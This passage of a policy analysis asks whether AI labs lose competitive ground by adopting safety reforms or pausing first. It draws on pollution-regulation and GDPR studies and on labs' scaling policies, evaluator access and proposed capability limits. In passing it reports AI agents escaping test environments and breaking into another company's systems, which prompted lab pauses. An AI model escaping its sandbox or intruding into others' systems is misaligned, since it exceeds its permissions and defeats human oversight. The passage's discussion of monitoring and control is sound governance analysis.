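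It also assumes that a slower pace prevents accidents. OpenAI mainly responded by isolating its test environments better and monitoring more widely, and a lab could do both while continuing research at nearly full speed. The September escape happened after OpenAI had slowed down and announced new controls. A lab that slows its research without fixing the particular weakness may lose time and still have the accident.

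Parrack's argument is about the United States as a whole, which makes it easier to defend. Anthropic and Google could keep working while OpenAI paused, so the pause may not have delayed the best American model. An assessment of how the pause affected OpenAI itself has to compare it with those rivals too.

### What five cases can show

Labs are more likely to hold back when they have little to lose. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 when it had almost no customers, and it shelved GPT-6.1 just after launching three other models. A lab that expects a delay to ruin it will probably release its model, so it won't be among the examples of labs that held back. These examples therefore make holding back look less harmful than it would be for a typical lab.

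A lab that pauses because its agents have broken into another company's systems also has to deal with angry customers, investigators and emergency repairs. An analyst who attributes all the lab's later difficulties to the pause will overestimate how much a planned pause would set a lab back.

The labs' motives are also uncertain. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compares the summer of 2026 to a caution flag in motor racing, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently held models back. He thinks they may be alarmed by what they see, but other possible reasons he mentions include runaway spending and a shortage of computing power. If a lab lacks the chips to serve a model to everyone, it loses little by withholding it, and the case doesn't show how much a lab would lose by reforming. When both leading labs hold back at around the same time, there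 is also no unrestrained leader to compare them with.

Both companies could afford to wait. OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, so its reported $130 billion would last almost three years at that rate. Even so, the Financial Times reported that it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round in December. A delay that would hardly affect OpenAI could cause a smaller lab to fail if it depended on its next model to raise money.

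A lab may still use a model internally when customers cannot buy it. Anthropic could use Mythos to help its researchers before releasing it to the public, so the restriction may not have slowed its research. OpenAI's second pause was a harder test because it also stopped internal use. Future cases may be more like that one because OpenAI now requires models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether they behave as intended, before anyone uses them internally. If a model fails, the lab will lose research time as well as sales.

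The second pause lasted at most 11 days, and OpenAI could still sell its older models. No other case here came closer to a full halt, so these cases are very little evidence of what a lab would lose by stopping for several months.

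## What happened to industries and regions that were regulated first

AI labs have held back too rarely and too briefly to show how years of stricter rules affect a developer's competitive position. But governments have regulated factories more strictly in some regions than in others since the 1970s, and economists have published hundreds of studies of the results. More recent studies cover the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in the European Union in May 2018.

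In almost all these cases, a government imposed the rule on every firm in its territory. The evidence therefore applies more directly to a state that regulates its labs before other states do than to a lab that reforms alone.

### Two predictions about strict rules

Suppose two steelmakers differ only in the pollution rules they face. The one under stricter rules has higher costs, so it loses sales, and companies build their next steelworks where the rules are laxer. Economists call this prediction the pollution haven hypothesis. If it is right, some of the pollution moves abroad with the business. People who expect an American slowdown to give China the lead in AI make much the same argument.

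Michael Porter, a strategy professor at Harvard Business School, challenged this view in 1991, as Ambec, Cohen and colleagues (2011) recount in *The Porter Hypothesis at 20*. Porter and Claas van der Linde later argued that strict, well-designed rules make firms look for better ways of working, and that the savings can exceed the cost of complying. For example, a factory banned from pouring a solvent down the drain might find that recovering and reusing it is cheaper than buying more. They added that early regulation can give a country's firms a head start in clean technology, which foreign firms will need once their own governments follow.

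The OECD's *Productivity growth, environmental policies and the Porter Hypothesis* distinguishes three versions of the hypothesis. The weak version holds only that environmental rules stimulate innovation, while the strong version holds that they make firms more productive overall. The narrow version holds that gains are more likely when a policy puts a price on pollution than when it sets a fixed standard.

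Anthropic's classifiers fit the weak version. Redesigning them removed most of their running cost, but it did not make Anthropic more competitive than it would have been without screening. A first reformer can expect to gain on its rivals only if the strong version is true.

Many economists doubt the strong version, because firms already have a reason to change their methods if doing so would save money. Jaffe, Peterson and colleagues (1995), in *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, add that firms have limited resources for finding improvements. A search that a regulator requires may produce a good idea but displace a search that would have produced a better one.

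### Fifty years of pollution rules

By the time Jaffe and colleagues wrote their review, the United States had spent more than $1 trillion on pollution control since 1970, and many people suspected that this had contributed to the trade deficit. The researchers drew on more than 100 studies and found little evidence of a large loss of competitiveness. The estimated effects on exports and factory location were small, statistically insignificant or sensitive to the method.

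One reason is that compliance made up only about 2% of American industry's production costs on average, so differences in wages, energy and raw materials mattered more. Multinational firms were also reluctant to build dirtier plants abroad, even where the law allowed it. Similarly, a reform that took 2% of the computing power Gan's example lab uses for research would delay the lab by only about three days.

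Jaffe and colleagues caution that only two of the studies they reviewed accounted for differences in regulatory climate, such as delays and lawsuits. Most of the others judged strictness by pollution limits or by what firms spent on control equipment. This omission may matter more for AI than for steel, because a lab that is two months ahead could lose more by waiting for a permit than by paying for safeguards.

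*The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviewed two more decades of research, with much better data, and reached a similar conclusion. One study it reviewed covered trade among 42 countries from 1996 to 2011, using energy prices as a stand-in for the cost of climate policy. When the gap in energy prices between two countries widened by 10%, imports between them rose by only 0.2%, and these gaps explained 0.01% of the variation in trade.

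Losses are larger than these averages where firms can move easily. Under the US Clean Air Act, factories face stricter rules in counties that miss air quality standards. Dechezleprêtre and Sato report that within New York State, the stricter rules reduced the number of plants relocating to a county by nearly 63%. Wages, roads and customers are similar across counties in one state, so pollution rules matter more when a company chooses between them. Across the country, the counties with stricter rules lost about 590,000 jobs between 1972 and 1987, equal to 3.4% of American manufacturing employment, although some of those jobs probably moved to other counties.

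Competition among American labs is more like competition between those counties than trade between countries. The labs' models are about equally good and customers can switch easily, so a lab might lose some business over a cost too small to affect a nation's trade.

### Did innovation pay for the rules?

The weak version of the Porter hypothesis has good support. The EU's carbon market requires power stations and factories to hold permits for their emissions. Dechezleprêtre and Sato cite an estimate that it raised low-carbon innovation at covered companies by 30% relative to a comparison group. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, a meta-analysis of 58 papers, also finds that environmental rules generally increase green innovation.

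Some of this innovation replaced other work. In the studies that Dechezleprêtre and Sato reviewed, American paper mills under stricter rules invested more in pollution control and less in innovations that would have raised productivity. Carmakers' inventions for clean cars almost entirely replaced inventions for combustion engines. But *The impact of environmental regulation on clean innovation*, a later study by Benatti, Groiss and colleagues, found that tighter policy led firms to patent more climate technology without reducing their other patents. A lab under a strict monitoring rule might likewise hire more safety researchers, or it might move people from work on its next model and slow down.

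Evidence is much weaker for the strong version, in which flexible rules make a country more competitive over time. *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) combined more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications and found that the most likely result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more common in studies of regions or countries than in studies of firms or industries, which Cohen and Tubb consider consistent with the strong version.

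The OECD's research suggests a less encouraging explanation, that average productivity can rise because weak firms close, even if no individual firm improves. The research covers industries in 17 countries from 1990 to 2009 and firms in 11 countries from 2000 to 2009. After governments tightened their policies, the most productive fifth of firms became more productive, while the least productive half became less so. Firms far behind the best in their industry also seemed more likely to close.

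Size seems to help too. Benatti, Groiss and colleagues found in *Environmental regulation and productivity growth in the euro area* that tighter policy generally made heavily polluting firms less productive, but that large ones gained because they could raise money more easily and were more innovative. The leading AI labs are also large and innovative, which is mildly encouraging for them. But their closest rivals have the same strengths, so this does not show that one lab could gain on another by reforming first.

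*The joint impact of the European Union emissions trading system* compares companies in the EU's carbon market with similar ones outside it. The market cut emissions by about 10% between 2005 and 2012 without hurting the companies' profits or employment, and their revenue rose. This may be partly because governments gave away many of the permits. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, cites research that partly links productivity gains in Norwegian manufacturing to free permits. Companies can also report good results while investing elsewhere. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, a systematic review, reports evidence that some investment moved away from the EU's carbon market and China's pilot schemes. Its findings on trade in goods are mixed.

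According to Porter's theory, early regulation gives firms a head start. This is the part of the theory that matters most to a first reformer, but in 2017 Dechezleprêtre and Sato knew of no study that had tested whether such a head start makes firms more competitive in the long run.

### Europe's privacy law

The GDPR is closer to AI regulation because it applies to software companies that sell across borders. Firms must protect personal data, keep records of how they use it, report breaches, and correct or delete a person's data on request. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is greater.

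The law covers any company that offers goods or services to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. A European company must also follow it when serving Americans, while an American company does not have to. European firms therefore face the same rules as their foreign competitors in the EU but stricter rules abroad.

The most dramatic estimate comes from Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), who used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. They then modeled the market with and without the law and found that, in the long run, it reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third.

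Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had no control group, so it probably overstates how many apps left because of the law, and that other factors may explain the departures better. The study is also a poor measure of competitive disadvantage, because the law applied to American apps offered in Europe as well as to European ones. Europeans could have lost a third of their apps without European developers losing ground to American ones.

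*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compares venture investment in young technology companies in the EU, the United States and the rest of the world. After the law took effect in 2018, EU companies received fewer and smaller investments relative to companies elsewhere. The effect was strongest for newer companies, those that relied on data and those that sold to consumers. It was much weaker between 2016, when the EU passed the law, and 2018.

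Accounts differ on how much investment fell. A press release from DCI, a research group critical of the law, gives a 26.1% fall in the number of deals each month and a 33.8% fall in the average amount raised per deal. Together those would cut total investment by about half, whereas AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished In The Wake Of GDPR* reports a fall of 36%. The comparison with the United States also counts a deal twice if it moved there from Europe, because one side loses it and the other gains it. That exaggerates Europe's loss but is a reasonable way to measure its position relative to its competitors.

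The data cover less than a year after the law took effect, so the fall may have been temporary. *GDPR and the Localness of Venture Investment* (Jia and colleagues, 2019) also found that the fall was larger when the main investor was not in the same state or union as the company. An AI startup that depends on foreign investors might therefore lose funding after a new rule before it loses any customers.

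Established companies seem to have suffered much less. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European and American firms in the same industries. It excludes firms that used data centres on both sides of the Atlantic, leaving about 37,000 that the law covered either fully or not at all. Two years after the law took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American ones and used 15% less computing power.

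Demirer and colleagues then estimated that a 22% increase in the cost of data would explain this change. But data made up only 23% of firms' combined spending on data and computing, which was itself a small part of their total costs. The law therefore raised production costs by about 0.6% for software firms and less than 0.1% for manufacturers. Across the industries they studied, the increase still came to €18.1 billion a year.

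A safety measure with a similar percentage could burden an AI lab much more. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, which had an overhead of 23.7%, would use more than a tenth of the total computing power of Gan's example lab.

A 0.6% rise in costs may be consistent with a large fall in venture investment, because the two studies cover different companies and different costs. The cloud study includes only firms that were steady customers before the law took effect, so it leaves out companies that the law discouraged from starting. It also measures only costs that grow with production. It excludes fixed costs, such as appointing a data protection officer, which matter most to companies with few sales.

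Several of the findings suggest that the law favoured large firms. Demirer and colleagues found that the cost of data rose less for large firms, and they cite two other studies that found the law increased market concentration in advertising. A website that has to account for everyone it shares data with may prefer a few large advertising companies to many small ones.

### The Brussels effect

A first reformer is at less of a disadvantage if its rules spread. The law professor Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread to other countries because the European market is so large. A company that wants to sell in Europe has to follow European rules wherever it is based. If making one version of its product is cheaper than making two, it follows those rules everywhere. It then has a reason to want similar laws at home, because they would impose the same costs on domestic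 rivals that do not sell in Europe. Other governments may also copy the law.

Privacy law seems to have spread partly in this way. Demirer and colleagues cite a count of 157 countries with data protection laws by early 2022, and Britain kept a close copy of the GDPR when it left the EU. The count does not show how many of those countries would have passed a law anyway. The GDPR's influence also had limits, as the 26% gap in stored data shows. American firms that operated only at home had no European sales to protect and did not cut back as European firms did.

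For AI, the Brussels effect is still mostly a prediction, because the EU has only begun to enforce its AI Act and has postponed parts of it. Whether the effect occurs depends largely on whether labs can cheaply treat Europe differently. Safety training changes the model itself, so a lab that wanted to limit it to Europe would have to maintain two models. Identity checks and conversation screening are easier to limit to European accounts. A lab can also release a model later in Europe, so a long testing period there would delay its European sales without delaying its research.

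One early sign suggests that European standards have not become normal practice. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6, far fewer than the 20 in the EU's code of practice, though Anthropic's own staff may have tested the model for longer.

A rule about sales has little influence over a rival that does not need the European market. A Chinese lab could develop a powerful model for its own government without selling anything in Europe. The Brussels effect is therefore more useful for protecting customers than for slowing a race between states.

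### How closely these industries resemble AI

| Rule | Lasting prize for being first? | Same rule for foreign sellers? | Who is hit hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution limits on factories | Rarely | Usually not | Heavy polluters, less productive firms, builders of new plants |
| The GDPR | In some markets | Yes, for sales in the EU | Newer and smaller companies |
| Safety tests for AI models sold in the EU | Disputed | Yes | Probably smaller developers |
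| A national limit on AI research | Disputed | No | The country's leading labs |

Pollution limits usually govern how domestic factories operate, so a foreign steelmaker can ignore them and still export to the country that imposed them. Whether the GDPR applies to a company depends largely on where its customers are. An AI law can take either form. Requiring safety tests for every model sold in a country does not put local labs behind foreign ones in that market. But if the government limits how much computing power local labs may use for research, foreign labs can continue without that limit and sell the results there.

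The older evidence is less reassuring because a lead in AI might bring a lasting advantage. A steelmaker that loses a year to refitting its plant can usually go back to selling steel on much the same terms. If Arbel and Tokson are right that leads in AI do not last, the pollution studies are a fair guide to reforms that mainly cost money, such as screening conversations or publishing risk reports. They are a poor guide to a long research slowdown, because none of the rules they studied required an industry's best firms to develop their next product more slowly. This is especially true if AI that builds better AI can turn a short lead into a permanent one.

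AI rules may burden new entrants more than the leading labs. According to Dechezleprêtre and Sato, the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments added $5 million to $10 million to the cost of building a new cement plant in the United States, but did not raise the cost of making each extra tonne of cement. In surveys that Demirer and colleagues cite, the cost of complying with the GDPR ranged from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for the largest. OpenAI, with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, takes in $70 million in roughly half a day. A startup might need a new round of investment to pay even $1.7 million.

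## Writing company commitments that take competitors into account

A privacy law binds every company that sells in the territory it covers, but a company's promise binds only that company, and its board can usually withdraw it. A lab that wants to reform before governments act therefore has to decide how far its promise should depend on what other labs do. An unconditional promise could leave the lab far behind its competitors, while one that depends too much on their actions may never require the lab to do anything.

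The promises labs have made so far take four forms, and companies often combine several in one document.

| Form of promise | Example | What it can cost the first reformer | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Not training a model without adequate safeguards | A delay of any length | The company rewrites it when it looks too expensive |
| Conditional on rivals | Delaying only while ahead | At most the lead | The company cannot tell whether the condition holds, or does not want to |
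| Matching the strictest rival | Adopting any better safeguard a rival uses | Little, until a rival moves | Every lab waits for another to go first |
| Disclosure only | Publishing regular reports on risk | Staff time, and some information that helps rivals | Outsiders cannot check it, or nobody acts on it |

### Anthropic's promise of 2023

Anthropic has tried all four. It published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes that version as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. If the safeguards took a year longer to build than the model, Anthropic would have to wait a year, whatever OpenAI or Google did.

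From October 2024, a footnote in Anthropic's policy covered the possibility that a rival would reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it might then lower its own safeguards, because its models would add little to the danger. In that case, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic could also revise the details of its commitments. In 2024 it admitted finishing one round of tests three days late and lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six (Anthropic, 2026). It argued that the shorter interval had made its teams test often instead of thoroughly. In May 2025, eight days before it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed their security standard so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It said the main danger at that level came from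 large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, which has little to do with theft by a few employees. Both reasons are plausible, but in both cases Anthropic relaxed a standard that it had to meet itself.

### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the commitment to reduce the company's own risks to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. It gives a "collective action problem" as the reason. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

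This argument is close to Polborn's model, in which the most reckless developer determines the danger. Both fit misuse better than they fit a lab losing control of its own AI, because in that case one lab's pause could reduce the danger even if the others continued.

The new policy separates what Anthropic expects to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that using or stealing the model would not make anyone, including teams backed by the most capable states, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, complete records of its important development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and published reports. It could do all of this work and still be unable to make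 the argument it recommends.

### The competitor appendix

Anthropic did keep some promises to delay, but it made them depend on its rivals. "Appendix A: Commitments Related to Competitors" covers three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | It will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
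| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of that kind | It will match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can judge, and will delay until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match or exceed that standard, but will not necessarily delay |

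The three commitments have the same wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). That version took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest in early December. In the introduction to the appendix, however, Anthropic now adds that it may also hold back a model in other circumstances and "would strongly consider" a pause even in cases the table does not cover. It describes this as a clarification, since nothing in version 3.0 stopped it from pausing.

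The definition of "highly capable" has changed more, and the two commitments to delay apply only to models that meet it. In version 3.0, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. In version 3.4, a model qualifies if either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

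Suppose AI tools make researchers twice as productive, but the remaining problems are twice as hard, so progress continues at its old speed. Under version 3.4, this does not count as a doubling, even though progress would be much slower without the tools. Anthropic chose this definition because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend is not evidence of that. But the narrower definition also postpones when the commitments to delay begin.

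That moment may be close. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a November 2026 Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. The commitments to delay would also depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors.

### The case the appendix leaves out

Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model, a rival is about to have one too, and the rival's safeguards are poor. Anthropic then has no clear lead, and not every competitor is careful, so neither of its commitments to delay applies. In this situation, where people most fear a race, Anthropic promises only to consider a pause.

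The first commitment is unlikely to apply while American labs are so close together. With a rival two months behind, Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that nobody else would have such a model soon. If Anthropic did have a long lead, the commitment would limit how much of it was lost. For example, Anthropic might have a six-month lead, stop considering it significant at three months, and need nine months to build the safeguards. A rival that kept working would cut the lead to three months after three months, so the commitment would stop applying before the safeguards were finished.

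- Under the 2023 promise, Anthropic waits nine months and ends up three months behind.
- Under the appendix, it must wait only three months. It keeps a three-month lead, but the safeguards are a third finished.

The appendix therefore limits the protection the commitment offers as well as the competitive disadvantage it creates. Anthropic also does not define a "significant" lead, so outsiders would find it hard to show that the company had resumed too early.

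The second commitment depends on every competitor at the frontier. If four competitors each had an independent 80% chance of making a convincing case for safety, the chance that all four would succeed would be 0.8⁴, or 41%. A single open-weight model could prevent all of them from succeeding, because people who download the model can remove its safeguards, so its developer would struggle to argue that nobody could misuse it.

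Anthropic acknowledges that these commitments are limited and that it will often lack the information to tell whether one applies. In those cases, it has to use its judgement while it has strong commercial reasons to carry on.

### Do voluntary promises bind anyone?

Critics can point to the history of Anthropic's policy as evidence that such commitments do not bind a company. Anthropic made a promise without limiting how much it might have to sacrifice to keep it, and withdrew the promise before any large sacrifice was required. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic has to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so its rivals and the public may get no warning.

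In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Techkoll reports that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised Anthropic in November for racing towards AI that can build itself.

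GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, is more sympathetic in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice. It also values the new reports and goals for their transparency, although they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. Its main worry is that, because Anthropic was the first to publish a policy of this kind, other companies could use its retreat as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without putting enough in their place. GovAI thinks that whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how those companies react.

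Anthropic argues that a promise to stop on its own could leave the world less safe, and that it remains free to stop whenever it thinks it should. It has since used that freedom to delay its next model's main training by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment, and was not responding to a security incident. Anthropic said it would wait longer if necessary. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up.

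Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks was roughly the gap between OpenAI and Google on Epoch AI's index in May. So a company can slow down meaningfully without a binding promise. But a rival deciding whether to slow down too needs to know what Anthropic will do next month, and it can't learn that from a voluntary delay.

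GovAI is probably right that Anthropic would not have kept the old promise if keeping it had meant falling far behind. An unconditional promise is believable when the company could afford to keep it even if no competitor followed. The policy still contains promises that do not depend on rivals, but they cost much less. For example, Anthropic says it will keep protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as its current ones, including classifiers at least as robust as the original version. After the redesign, the classifiers add about 1% to the cost of running a model.

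### Clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), published ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with "high" or "critical" capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

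Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) is looser and has no list of conditions like OpenAI's. It presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and Google DeepMind's own use of them may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) has a similar effect through the way it defines its threshold. Meta says it will stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if it cannot reduce the risk. On a literal reading, once a rival's model makes the same attack possible, Meta's model no longer enables it uniquely. The threshold would then rise without Meta having to change its rules or announce anything.

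| Company | What a careless rival changes | What the company must do first |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No commitment to delay applies | Explain the comparison with rivals in a published report, and get approval from the board and the trust, if the comparison plays a major role |
| OpenAI | It may weaken safeguards in that area | Confirm the facts, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, announce the change, stay stricter than the rival |
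| Google DeepMind | It may not adopt its recommended safeguards | Nothing specific |
| Meta | Its own model may no longer count as uniquely dangerous | Nothing specific |

Anthropic's procedure covers cases where it finds that AI like its own poses a high risk across the industry, but justifies going ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway. The company must then publish a report on how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and how much that comparison influenced the decision. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and one other officer can normally approve such a report, but the board and the trust must also approve it when the comparison with rivals plays a major role.

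### Deterrent or way out?

In principle, a threat to respond in kind can keep everyone careful, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A clause like OpenAI's could work the same way if a rival expected any advantage from cutting its safeguards to disappear immediately.

OpenAI's threat to drop a safeguard if a rival does probably deters very little in practice. A rival that drops a safeguard that uses about 1% of its computing power for running models gets that computing power back, and perhaps annoys fewer customers. If OpenAI then drops the same safeguard, the rival loses a small advantage but keeps the saving. The threat would matter much more if OpenAI's clause covered a slowdown rather than safeguards, because a rival could gain several months by racing alone.

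The clause is also one-sided, because OpenAI says what it may do if a rival is careless but does not promise to do more if a rival is careful. Anthropic's second commitment does promise this. If all its competitors can show that their systems are safe, Anthropic has to wait until it is as careful as they are. That gives a careful lab some reason to publish its evidence, since this could help hold Anthropic to the same standard. The incentive is weak, though, because one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the promise.

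These clauses also create a problem when several companies have them. Suppose five labs each consider a one-point rise in the chance of severe harm too small to be meaningful. If they relax their safeguards one after another, and each measures the change from the level the previous lab left behind, the chance rises by five points without any lab breaking its promise. OpenAI's requirement to stay stricter than the careless developer limits how far it can relax its safeguards, but a lab can meet that requirement by staying only slightly above a very low standard.

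There is a sensible case for adjusting commitments on misuse somewhat in response to competitors, because blocking help that anyone can get from a downloadable model inconveniences defenders and protects few people. But a rival's failure to monitor its agents does not make it safer for OpenAI to stop monitoring its own.

A lab that wants a conditional promise to influence its rivals, and not merely to excuse itself, could therefore write it differently. It could:

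- name the observable event that releases it, and let an outside evaluator confirm that the event has happened
- give notice before it relaxes anything, so that the rival has time to reverse course
- commit to restoring the safeguard once the rival adopts one
- exclude dangers that come mainly from its own systems.

All four make it harder for the lab to leave early. They add little to the disadvantage of staying, since the lab can still leave if the rival really does race ahead. The main added disadvantage is the notice period. A lab with a two-month lead could give two weeks' notice without losing its lead, but not six months'.

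### How quickly rivals matched an offer of access

Amodei (2026) thinks a first reformer can influence its rivals without threatening them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices attract staff, and sometimes customers and good press, until competitors copy those practices. When a recruit has chosen Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

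If this is right, some reforms help the first company that adopts them to hire, at least until others adopt them too. Amodei says the effect is stronger for the leading company, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He offers no figures for either claim and has an obvious interest in both, but the events of autumn 2026 provide a partial test.

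On September 12, Amodei announced that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Within a week, *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) reported on a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for such arrangements.

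Putting the promise into practice took longer. On September 22, OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess its models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). A week later, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) is more critical, summarizing the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

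OpenAI announced its first evaluators 65 days after Altman's promise, on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, and sets out rules on the scope of their work, secure workspaces, disputes, conflicts of interest and when they may publish. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

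Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that OpenAI's programme does not meet Altman's promise, but welcomes it because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to set it up. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the earlier, stronger promise. A company that has made two promises on the same subject can choose which one to be judged by, so a weak agreement among many companies may undercut a stronger promise that one of them has already made.

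Anthropic went first and lost very little, because research can continue while the evaluators work. Its main competitor matched the promise within a day and part of its substance within about two months. Anthropic did influence its competitor, but on a reform that threatened no company's position. By early December, competitors had not matched Anthropic's six-week delay, though it had been public for only a few days.

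### Limits on capability, and how to measure them

On November 30, the day Amodei announced the delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Because the proposal is for an agreement among labs, OpenAI gives up little until others accept it.

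Such an agreement needs a measure of capability that every lab accepts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N pieces of text that actually come next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N)

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it 50% has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would be a figure that no lab could go below without showing that its safeguards were good enough. The measure is attractive because it is a single number that a lab can calculate before turning a model into a product.

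Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a perplexity limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text. A lab could stop just short of the limit and keep improving its model in ways perplexity does not measure.

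Comparing labs would also be difficult. OpenAI had measured its models' perplexity on its own code, and comparing perplexities measured on different texts reveals little. Someone would have to test every lab's models on the same material and make sure that none of the models had been trained on it. Kaplan's objections do not rule out an agreement, but they suggest that it would need several measures and people inside each lab to check them. Without the evaluators' access, no lab could be confident that the others were respecting a limit.

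The exchange also shows how readily labs will match a disclosure. OpenAI published its perplexity record on November 22, which Mowshowitz called an excellent sign, and Anthropic published its figures 12 days later. But these figures reveal something about capability, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, openness about capability can make a race more dangerous.

### A first step that gives nothing away

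In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a first step that reveals no capabilities and requires no slowdown. A lab that takes it alone has almost nothing to lose, so the usual argument against going first does not apply.

Parts of Anthropic's policy already fit that description. It identifies who decides whether a model goes ahead and when the board must agree. It gives staff a way to report breaches anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. Competitors learn nothing about Anthropic's models from these rules and could adopt the same ones without delaying their own models.

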